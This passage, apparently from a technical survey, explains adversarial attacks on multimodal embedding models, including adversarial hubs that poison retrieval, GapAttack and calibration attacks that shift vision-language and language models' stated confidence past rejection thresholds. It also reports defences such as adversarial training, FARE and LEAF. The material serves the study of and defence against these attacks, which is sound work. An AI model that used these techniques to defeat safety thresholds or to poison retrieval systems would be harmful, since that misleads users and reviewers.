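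An altered picture of a dog can lie closer to the word "goldfish" than a real photograph of a goldfish does, because contrastive training doesn't require true pairs to be very close, only closer than mismatched ones.

In the table above, a photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with its own label and 0.09 with a random one. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, so the difference of 0.20 becomes 20, and the wrong label gets e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths, of the right label's weight. With 30,000 wrong captions all this far away, the loss would be about 0.00006, and training would barely move the true pair closer together. Real batches contain some captions that are nearly right, so the loss is higher, but it still depends on the true caption's margin over the others rather than on its absolute similarity to the photograph.

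The attacker, by contrast, maximises the similarity directly, and can adjust about 150,000 pixel values, while ImageBind's embedding has only 1,024 numbers. A genuine photograph's embedding probably also reflects details that its caption leaves out, such as the background, which lowers its similarity to the caption's embedding.

### Hubs: one picture for thousands of searches

Some items in an embedding space, called hubs, happen to lie near many unrelated queries, which is a known problem in search. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) created hubs on purpose by altering a picture to bring its embedding close to the average of a sample of queries. Text-only corpus poisoning also aims for such an average, but here the attacker can adjust pixels instead of searching for tokens.

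The main test used 5,000 photographs from COCO and 25,000 captions as search queries. The researchers averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, changed one photograph by up to 16/255 to bring its embedding close to that average, and added it to the collection. They repeated this 100 times. On ImageBind, the altered photograph came first for about 21,000 of the 25,000 captions, while the unaltered photograph that came first most often did so for 102. Across four encoders, the average success rate ranged from 62% to 98%. Halving the maximum change to 8/255 lowered the rate on ImageBind from 85% to 63%.

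The correct photograph's chance of ranking first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but its chance of being in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because a single hub takes only one place. A tester who checks only whether the correct photograph is in the top ten could miss the attack.

The cosine similarities explain why one altered photograph can match so many captions. The captions' average cosine with one another was about 0.22. By the square-root rule for text retrieval, a single point could therefore average about 0.47 with all of them. The captions' average embedding reached 0.45, and the altered photograph reached 0.39. Genuine photographs averaged only 0.31 with their own captions, so the altered photograph was typically closer to a caption than the correct photograph was.

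Image-to-image search was harder to attack. On ImageBind, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries in a collection of 200 bird photographs. Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest that embeddings cluster by medium, so a genuine match in the same medium is closer to the query and harder to outrank.

These results don't show that one picture could dominate a large image search engine. The COCO collection had 5,000 items, whereas the text retrieval tests used millions. A larger collection would contain more genuine pictures close to each query, and some would outrank the hub.

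The attacker also needs to know roughly what people search for. A hub made from the captions of a video collection was the top search result for 35.8% of COCO captions, compared with 4.8% for one made from captions about birds.

Hubs aimed at one subject depend less on this. The researchers grouped the captions from both the video collection and COCO by similarity. Hubs made from a group's video captions were the top search result for 91.1% of the COCO captions in that group.

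Subject hubs also escape a defence that works well against general ones. The defence keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of items that come first for any of them. It cut the general hub's rate of coming first from 85.1% to zero, but the rate for hubs aimed at groups of similar captions only from 100% to 95.3%. These hubs escaped the defence, though they were not designed to, because they rank high for too few ordinary queries to stand out.

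Transfer again depended on how closely the encoders were related. Hubs prepared on three encoders and tested on the fourth ranked first for about 77% of captions on ImageBind, which is closely related to one of the other three, but for only 0.2% on AudioCLIP.

### The gap between media

Pictures and text occupy separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. In CLIP, where every embedding has length 1, they found a distance of 0.82 between the average picture embedding and the average text embedding. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (July 2026) still described the gap as often pronounced in models like CLIP.

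Liang and colleagues (2022) trace the gap to the start of training. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. Contrastive training then doesn't bring the cones together.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every picture has the value a along some direction and every text has the value b. The squared distance between any picture and any text is then

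(a − b)² + the squared distance in all other directions

The first term is the same for every pair, matched or mismatched. The contrastive loss depends only on how pairs score relative to each other, so the term cancels out and minimizing the loss doesn't require shrinking it. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove that training can reach this state when the two media start in tight, well-separated clusters.

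Other explanations for the gap remain possible. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several, including too little training and differences in how much information pictures and captions carry. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained in a simulation that removed several suspected causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself.

Chowers and colleagues also found that moving the text embeddings towards the image embeddings made a model's answers more stable under random noise, rounding and rephrased text, without reducing its accuracy. None of these changes is an attack, so the results don't show that closing the gap would stop an attack.

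### GapAttack: where the embedding lies also matters

An ordinary illusion pulls a picture's embedding towards a text, and therefore across the gap. Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, asked whether this affects the systems that use the embedding. Their attack maximises

cos(E(x + δ), t) + λ (t − E(x + δ)) · g

where t is the target text's embedding and g is a vector of length 1 that points from the average picture to the average text. The first term brings the picture closer to the target. The second rewards it for staying on the picture side of the gap, and λ sets how much that counts. The researchers chose λ so that altered pictures would lie, on average, as far along the gap as ordinary ones, without using any output from the systems they attacked.

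A made-up example suggests why this might help. Suppose the text "cat" has a value of 0.6 along the gap and 0.8 in a direction that stands for cats. A picture's cosine with the text is then 0.6 times its position along the gap plus 0.8 times its cat value. A picture at −0.3, on the picture side, needs a cat value of 0.85 to reach a cosine of 0.5, while a picture that has crossed to 0.6 needs only 0.175. The two pictures are equally similar to the text, but most of the second picture's similarity comes from its position along the gap rather than its cat value.

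The best test of this idea, run on ImageBind with 100 images, compared attacks at equal similarity to the target. An attack counted as successful if the target was among the ten best matches, out of 1,000 classes, for the resulting caption or generated picture.

| Cosine with target | Captions, similarity only | Captions, GapAttack | Generated pictures, similarity only | Generated pictures, GapAttack |
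|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | 24% | 24% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 47% | 57% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 49% | 69% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 51% | 80% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 56% | 81% | 90% |

GapAttack did better in all ten comparisons. Several of the differences are only a few images, and the rows reuse the same 100 photographs, so the results are weaker evidence than ten separate tests would be. The ordinary attack's caption rate fell slightly between 0.6 and 0.7, which suggests that greater similarity doesn't always help.

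The controls used 350 images, a CLIP encoder and two captioning systems trained on different collections. In these controls, each attack was scored by its best result at any similarity level.

| Attack | Classification | First captioner | Second captioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 100% | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| Random direction in place of the gap | 99.7% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| GapAttack | 100% | 57.4% | 64.9% |

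The random direction made the attack worse, so not every second goal helps. Classification hardly changed, so a tester who measured only that would have seen little difference between the three attacks.

The researchers also trained a captioner on text embeddings, and it too was easier to fool from the picture side (72.0%) than from the text side (57.4%). This counts against the explanation that captioners trained on picture embeddings handle embeddings from the text side badly. It fits the idea that an embedding can become more similar to its target by crossing the gap, without taking on much of the target's meaning.

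The advantage has limits. In image search, GapAttack did better at three similarity levels and worse at five. After JPEG compression, the two attacks had almost the same average success rate on captions (23.2% and 23.4%). The budget was 32/255, twice the usual limit, so the changes may be easy to see.

### Are some media easier to attack than others?

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, attacked three encoders like ImageBind with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They conclude that non-visual inputs, such as sound and point clouds (sets of points describing a 3D shape), are especially vulnerable. The table shows accuracy on UniBind, the only one of the three that handles every medium they tested.

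| Input | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 82.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Video (UCF-101) | 74.3% | 20.3% | 12.5% |
| Thermal images | 72.9% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Sound | 70.6% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| Point clouds | 71.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures support the conclusion for point clouds but not for sound. At 2/255, UniBind lost 95% of its accuracy on photographs and 89% on sound. Robustness can depend as much on the encoder as on the medium. Video looks fairly robust here, but on LanguageBind, another of the three encoders, accuracy on the same videos fell from 71.5% to 0.4%.

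The tasks also differ in difficulty. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the thermal test has only two, so a small move is more likely to reach a wrong class on ImageNet. The number of classes can't explain why point clouds, which had 40, did worst.

A more serious problem is that the same budget means different things in different media. A change of 2/255 is less than 1% of a pixel's brightness range. In a point cloud it moves points in space, and in sound it may alter a spectrogram or the waveform. This can make a large difference even within one medium. In the tests of adversarial illusions on sound, an attack with a maximum change of 0.005 gave 13% of recordings the attacker's label on ImageBind, which uses spectrograms, and 93% on AudioCLIP, which uses the waveform. The nominal budget was the same, though the encoders also differ in other ways.

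Having less training data might also weaken non-visual encoders, but it does not seem to be the decisive factor. ImageBind's image encoder learned from billions of captioned pictures, while the collections for some other media were so small that its developers repeated them 50 times, yet photographs did not hold up much better than sound. A fairer comparison would set each medium's budget at the smallest change that people notice and use the same number of classes for each.

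## Confident wrong outputs: causes, measurement and use

A classifier first computes a raw score for each label. The softmax function then converts the scores z into probabilities p:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A model's confidence in its answer is the largest probability it assigns to any label. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the labels' scores, and each extra point of difference multiplies the ratio of two labels' probabilities by about 2.7. A modest shift in the scores can therefore turn a narrow correct answer into a confident wrong one. In an invented example, an attack on a news classifier lowers the correct label's score by 2 and raises a wrong label's score by 2, which multiplies the ratio of the wrong label's probability to the correct label's by about 55.

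| Topic | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World (correct) | 2.0 | 57% | 0.0 | 3% |
| Sci/Tech | 1.5 | 34% | 3.5 | 94% |
| Business | 0.0 | 8% | 0.0 | 3% |
| Sports | −2.0 | 1% | −2.0 | under 1% |

Many small changes to an input can add up to a shift of this size. In the first section's linear classifier, changing every input value by 0.01 was enough to flip the answer. Changing each by 0.04 would lower confidence in the right answer from 0.60 to 0.03, leaving 0.97 for the wrong one. An attack can keep changing the input in the same direction after the label flips, so adversarial examples don't have to be borderline cases.

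### Wrong, confident and badly calibrated

An output is confidently wrong if it is incorrect and the model gave it a high probability. Calibration describes many outputs together rather than a single one. A model is well calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of its answers that are right matches that confidence. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

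The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and gets 570 right, and gives 400 with 70% confidence and gets 240 right. The first group has no gap and the second has a gap of 0.10, so the error is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. The first group still contains 30 wrong answers, the number expected at 95% confidence, so one confident mistake is not evidence of bad calibration.

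An attack can also ruin a model's calibration without causing any new mistakes. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) altered images to raise or lower a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. They did this using gradients and also using queries that returned only scores. In the most damaging version, the attacker raises confidence on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones.

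For a model with accuracy q and K labels, the worst possible result is (1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K. A wrong answer given with full confidence adds a gap of 1. A right answer adds at most 1 − 1/K, because the label the model chooses always has a confidence of at least 1/K. A classifier with 100 labels could therefore reach 0.991 while remaining 90% accurate.

### High confidence on altered text and on nonsense

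Ebrahimi and colleagues changed one letter in a news story, and the classifier's prediction went from 57% World to 95% Sci/Tech. That change shifted the difference between the two classes' logits by at least 3.2. In another story, replacing the first "p" in "opposition" with "B" moved the prediction from 75% World to 94% Business.

Two examples are too few to judge calibration, but the researchers also ran a larger test in which an attack succeeded only if the classifier gave a wrong label with a required level of confidence. When that level was 0.9, HotFlip's beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories. A well-calibrated classifier would be wrong on at most 10% of the answers it gave with that much confidence, so this one was very badly calibrated on attacked text. A greedy search fooled it less often, especially when the required confidence was high, so a tester using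 a weak search could easily conclude, wrongly, that confident errors are rare.

Models can also be confident about inputs that have no right answer. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved meaningless images by changing them at random and keeping the versions that a network gave a higher probability for some label. A network trained on handwritten digits soon gave 99.99% confidence to images that looked nothing like digits.

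AlexNet, which chooses among 1,000 kinds of object, generally gave higher confidence to images with regular patterns than to images that looked like television static. For the static images, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 labels reached at least 99%. For the patterned images, the median was 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of the patterned images had some feature of the object, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. AlexNet seems to have needed only the features that set one label apart from the others.

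The search selected for high confidence, so these results show that such images exist, but not that networks are confident about most meaningless images. Fooling images are also hard to eliminate. The researchers retrained the digit network with the fooling images as an extra class, but the search still found new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word in a text input that mattered least to the model, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One question asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on. When it was reduced to the single word "did", a reading-comprehension model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

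Across three tasks, the shortened texts averaged about two words or fewer. The models' confidence rose on the task of answering questions about pictures and fell slightly on the other two. With the shortened questions, people's accuracy on the picture task fell from 76% to 41%, and their reading comprehension score fell from 81 to 32.

The models' answers hadn't changed, so this is evidence of unwarranted confidence rather than new errors. Some of that confidence may reflect real patterns in the data. If most questions about flowers in a dataset ask for their colour, "yellow" is a reasonable answer to the one-word question "flower?". But that doesn't justify confidence above 80%, which the model had both before and after the cuts.

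### Why ReLU networks can stay confident far from their data

Confident wrong outputs come partly from training. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as a model grows more confident in the correct label, even when its answer is already right, and ordinary training data contain no nonsense inputs from which the model could learn to be unsure. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the design of many networks also contributes.

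A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from ReLUs and linear operations divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input. The argument then has three steps:

1. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.
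2. In that last region, label k's score is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The label with the largest vₖ · x eventually has the highest score, and its lead over every other label grows in proportion to α.
3. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a probability that approaches 1.

For example, if the lead grows by 0.2 for each unit of α, a two-label network is 88% confident at α = 10 and more than 99.99% confident at α = 50. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only raises the α needed to reach a given confidence.

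The theorem requires that the network is piecewise linear, that its inputs are unbounded, and that no two labels have identical vₖ in the last region. Even then, it holds only for almost every direction. Pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also tested images. They scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident, then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. On four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence.

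The theorem doesn't explain why changing one letter fools a news classifier, because the changed text is still close to real news. It also doesn't directly cover most language models, since attention layers aren't piecewise linear and token embeddings come from a fixed table.

Some network designs avoid high confidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that a network whose units respond only near stored training examples gives almost equal probabilities to all labels far from those examples. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that outscores the ordinary labels far from the training data, so confidence in those labels can't become arbitrarily high there.

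### Similarity as an embedding model's confidence

Systems built on embedding models often treat similarity as confidence. For example, a search engine might hide results with a cosine similarity below 0.8, or a website might merge two questions if their similarity is above 0.95.

Attackers can raise this score too. On E5, the passages that Ben-Tov and Sharif made with GASLITE reached a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for passages stuffed with the query. Any cutoff that accepts the stuffed passages also accepts the GASLITE passages.

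A cosine similarity of 0.97 doesn't mean a 97% chance that the passage is relevant. Unrelated texts score much higher on E5 than on MiniLM, so the same score means different things on different models. A developer can calibrate the scores by having people judge a sample of results and measuring what share is relevant at each level of similarity. But that calibration holds only for passages like those in the sample, so it isn't reliable for passages crafted to fool the model.

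### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model's confidence can come from the probabilities that softmax assigns to the tokens in its answer, or from a number the model generates when a user asks for a confidence estimate. The model generates that number as text, the same way it generates the rest of its answer.

Stated confidence can be badly calibrated even without an attack. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence for each of four answers. Only one answer could be right, so the four confidences should have added up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that stated confidence depends on the answer a model has committed to, and hardly at all on whether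 it is true. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), reasoning models' confidence clustered around 93–95% for both right and wrong answers.

Ordinary adversarial examples barely change the confidence that language models state. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested language models on film reviews altered to fool sentiment classifiers. The altered reviews lowered the models' accuracy, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%.

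Obadinma and Zhu also attacked stated confidence directly, by editing questions to lower it. One of their attacks lowered GPT-4o's confidence on 46.7% of questions, by an average of 11.9 percentage points, and changed a quarter of its correct answers. Their strongest attack added a fixed string of words to the instructions. In the worst case, it lowered the average confidence of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, by about 30 points.

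Averaged over all the tests on Llama-3-8B, the optimised strings changed 55.9% of the model's correct answers and random strings changed 45.2%, so most of the changes probably came from disturbing the prompt, not from the optimisation. The effect on confidence was specific to the attack, since the optimised strings lowered it by an average of 10.3 points and the random ones by 0.3. The models tested are now old, and the attacks only lowered confidence, so these results don't show how easily an attacker could make a recent model sound surer of a wrong answer.

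In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) lowered a model's confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones with image changes of up to 8/255, without changing one character of the answers. This is possible because a model that always writes the most probable token gives the same answer whether that token has a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

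The researchers measured the attack's effect with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They tested four open models on three sets of questions, using seven measures of confidence, including token probability and small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. Without an attack, the median AUROC across the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83. With the attack, the median was 0.09 or lower for every model and dataset, so wrong answers nearly always got more confidence than right ones.

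That attacker knew which answers were right. For two of the measures, the researchers also simulated an attacker who didn't know, and who lowered high confidence and raised low confidence. AUROC then fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, still worse than guessing. Both attackers needed the model's weights, and the models were fairly small, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers didn't attack methods that ask the model several times and compare the answers.

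### Rejecting low-confidence inputs

Many systems act on an answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, and send the rest to a person. This stops attacks that finish as soon as the label changes. In the earlier invented example, TextFooler stopped when the classifier labelled a film review negative with 0.53 confidence, so a threshold of 0.6 would have sent the altered review to a person. The attacker would have needed more word swaps to pass the threshold, and the review might have lost its meaning.

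An attacker who knows about the threshold can aim for confidence from the start. The usual attack lowers the probability of the correct label, and can finish with 5% on that label and about 32% on each of three wrong ones, which a threshold of 0.6 rejects. The attacker can instead maximise the probability of the most likely wrong label:

max over δ of max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x + δ)

where y is the correct label and δ is a change within the budget. This might leave 20% on the correct label and 75% on one wrong label. The correct label does better than before, but the wrong answer passes the threshold.

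Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, used this objective to attack image classifiers. They set a confidence threshold that let through 99% of the unaltered images that the classifier labelled correctly. On three datasets, ordinary classifiers had error rates of 99.9% to 100% on the inputs that passed, so the threshold gave almost no protection.

Without this objective, a network can even be more confident on adversarial inputs than on real ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Hein and colleagues found that an ordinary network's average confidence was 94.9% on real test images and 100.0% (to one decimal place) on adversarial ones. Raising the confidence threshold would have rejected mostly real photographs.

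Khanmohammadi and colleagues got a similar result with a threshold for accepting a vision-language model's answers. They set it to accept 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. On one model and dataset, where half of all answers were right, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. A separate model that checked the answers resisted attack until the attacker could query it or use its gradients.

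Attackers can also exploit a confidence threshold without causing any wrong labels. By lowering the model's confidence in correct answers, they can flood human reviewers with cases the model would have handled correctly.

### What hiding the scores achieves

The confidence scores a system returns help a black-box attacker by showing whether a failed attempt came close. TextFooler uses them to find the important words, and Nguyen and colleagues' search uses them to choose which images to keep. If a system returns only labels, neither method works as designed.

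Label-only attacks still work when a model's confidence scores are hidden. In tests by Guo and colleagues, they beat TextFooler, though they changed more of the words. Hiding scores may therefore make attacks clumsier more than it prevents them. It does nothing against an attacker who prepares the example on a surrogate model, and it stops honest users from setting their own thresholds.

An attacker who can't see a language model's token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence instead. Obadinma and Zhu adapted TextFooler to rank words by this stated confidence. On two older models, their attack changed 22.2% of correct answers on average, while random synonym swaps, deletions and word reordering changed 42.0%. The comparison isn't quite fair because the random edits had more freedom to damage the question, but it suggests that stated confidence doesn't replace the information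 lost when token probabilities are hidden.

### Training a model to lose confidence

Developers can also train a model to be less confident on unreliable inputs. Feng and colleagues rewarded their models for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers when a text had been cut down to nonsense. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed almost the same, and it took fewer deletions to change the models' answers. On reading comprehension, the average length of the shortest questions that still produced the same answer rose from 2.3 words to 5.0.

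Hein and colleagues trained networks to give equal probability to every class on noise images, including noise that an attack had adjusted to raise confidence. On CIFAR-10, this also lowered average confidence on adversarial photographs, which weren't used in training, from 100% to 63%. But an adversarial photograph still got higher confidence than a real one about half the time (AUROC 0.51), so a confidence threshold couldn't separate them.

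Stutz and colleagues trained directly on adversarial images. Standard adversarial training teaches a model to give the correct label with high confidence everywhere within the budget. Their method instead teaches it to become unsure as the change grows. For a change of size d within a budget ε, the target for training is

λ × (all probability on the correct label) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability on every label)

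with λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰. With ten labels, the target for the correct one is 1 on an unaltered image, 0.41 when the change uses a tenth of the budget, and 0.10 when it uses all of it. The hope is that the model will also be unsure about larger or different changes, so that a threshold can reject them.

The table shows error rates among images that passed the 99% threshold, under the strongest of many attacks on each image. SVHN is a collection of house numbers cut from street photographs.

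| Training | SVHN, budget used in training | SVHN, twice that budget | CIFAR-10, budget used in training | CIFAR-10, twice that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 56.0% | 88.4% | 62.7% | 93.7% |
| Confidence-lowering | 39.1% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 92.4% |

Confidence-lowering training clearly helped on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse than adversarial training at the original budget and hardly better at twice that budget. Its advantage was larger against attacks that limited the overall size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel, with an error rate on CIFAR-10 of 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for adversarial training. It also reduced accuracy less on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, where the error rate without a threshold was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

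These models were also harder to test. On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error rate of 23.6% against confidence-lowering training, and combining all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For adversarial training, the rates were 52.1% and 56.0%. Relying on the best single run would therefore have overstated the advantage of confidence-lowering training.

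## Training and certifying models to resist altered inputs

A developer can train a model on adversarial examples so that attacks fail more often, or try to prove that no attack can succeed within a stated limit on changes to the input. Both usually reduce accuracy on unaltered ("clean") inputs, so a defence needs one score on clean inputs and another under attack.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the weights that do best against the worst allowed change to each training example:

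min over θ of Σᵢ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of L(θ, x′, yᵢ)

Here B(xᵢ) is the set of altered versions of example xᵢ that the perturbation budget allows. The inner maximum is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs the attack finds. Each update changes the model, so the developer has to rerun the attack on every batch.

For images, ten steps of projected gradient descent add ten forward and backward passes to the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eleven times as much computation. Text takes more because the attack has to search over tokens. One round of the shortlist-and-test search runs the model about 1,000 times for a 20-token text. For a training set of 120,000 stories, one round each would take 120 million runs even if every story were that short, and training usually goes through the data several times.

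In the HotFlip paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues reduced the computation in the inner step by calculating the gradient once per news story and then changing 20% of the characters at once, choosing the swaps with the highest estimated gains. They tested the trained classifier with the full beam search. As alternatives to this training, they tried training on random character changes and on noise added to the character embeddings.

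| Training | Error on clean stories | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real adversarial text helped most, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the beam-search attack being stronger than the quick version used in training. The test covered only character swaps, because insertions and deletions were too slow to generate during training. After this training, the classifier also misclassified about 47 fewer of the 7,600 unaltered test stories. That improvement could be partly chance, but there is no sign that the training reduced accuracy here.

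### Retraining CLIP's image encoder

Many vision-language models use CLIP's image encoder, so making that one encoder robust could protect all of them. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies adversarial training to CLIP as a classifier. It keeps the text encoder fixed and embeds a caption for each of ImageNet's classes. It then trains the image encoder φ to match altered pictures to the right caption:

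min over φ of Σ max over z of −log( exp(cos(φ(z), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), tₖ)) )

where z is any picture within the budget of the original, tₖ is the embedding of class k's caption, and y is the correct class.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with this loss in *Robust CLIP*. It uses only ImageNet's captions, so training can distort the encoder's response to everything else. It also depends only on the direction of the picture's embedding, so training can freely change the embedding's length, which matters for models such as LLaVA that use the embedding without normalising it.

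Their alternative, FARE, uses no captions or labels. It trains the encoder to give every altered picture the embedding that the original encoder φ₀ gave the unaltered one:

min over φ of Σ max over z of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

The unaltered picture is within the budget, so the loss also keeps clean embeddings close to their old values. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between a picture and any caption can change by at most 2d/r, where r is the original length of the picture's embedding and d is how far that embedding has moved. If the embedding had a length of 10 and moved by 0.5, no caption's similarity could change by more than 0.1.

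Training took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table shows CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5's captions of COCO photographs and CLIP's average accuracy on 13 classification datasets that it had not been retrained on.

| Encoder and training budget | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Classes, clean | Classes, 2/255 | Classes, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
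| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's main advantage is on clean inputs. Under attack, it clearly beats TeCoA on captions but not on classification, and when the attack size is 4/255, the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 does better than the FARE encoder trained at 2/255. TeCoA also does better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on.

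Clean accuracy fell much more on some datasets than on average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with the milder FARE encoder and to 18.3% with the stronger one. Preserving the embeddings of ImageNet photographs evidently doesn't preserve those of images that look very different.

TeCoA's scores also depend on how it was trained. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original version used a two-step attack and a budget of 1/255, and the ten-step attack that Schlarmann and colleagues used gives better results. The method can therefore score higher than the original version did.

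The robust encoders made it much harder to force LLaVA to write an exact sentence. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder and none succeeded against the robust ones. At 4/255, 2% to 3% of attempts succeeded against the encoders trained at 2/255, and none succeeded against those trained at 4/255. Each attempt ran for 10,000 steps, so this is a strong test of one kind of attack, but researchers have since designed other attacks for robust CLIP encoders.

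Swapping the encoder also stopped attacks prepared on another model. Pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 with the original CLIP encoder, but LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same pictures with the milder FARE encoder. However, the attacker had prepared the pictures using the original CLIP. An attacker who expects the FARE encoder can download it and prepare the pictures on it instead.

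### A robust text encoder

FARE protects only CLIP's image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAF, which applies the same objective to the text encoder. LEAF trains the encoder to give a caption with a changed character the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered caption.

Most of the work on LEAF went into speeding up the inner step of training, the search for an altered caption. LEAF's attack tries a space at 50 random positions in the caption, keeps the position where the space moves the embedding furthest, and then tries 50 random characters there. Captions of any length need the same number of trials, so the attack can process a whole batch at once. It took 3.2 seconds for 128 captions, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for Charmer, a stronger character attack. After one pass of training, accuracy under attack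 was almost the same whether training used LEAF's attack (59.8%) or Charmer (about 60.2%).

The researchers didn't let the training attack turn a word into a different English word. Otherwise it could change "cat" to "bat" and train the encoder to treat the two animals as the same. Without this rule, retraining the text encoder lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%.

The next table shows results for CLIP with each combination of encoders. The image attack had a budget of 2/255, and the text attack could change one character in a news story.

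| Robust encoders | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | News topics, clean | News topics, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image (FARE) | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text (LEAF) | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each robust encoder protects only its own kind of input. When people searched a photograph collection by caption, ordinary CLIP ranked the right picture first in 49.1% of searches, and a two-character attack cut that to 30.7%. With both robust encoders, the attack cut it from 48.7% to 40.2%.

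On news topics, training on random character edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 percentage points, about half the 18.7-point gain from training on the full attack. In the HotFlip experiment, training on random edits hardly helped, perhaps because the attacker could change many more characters.

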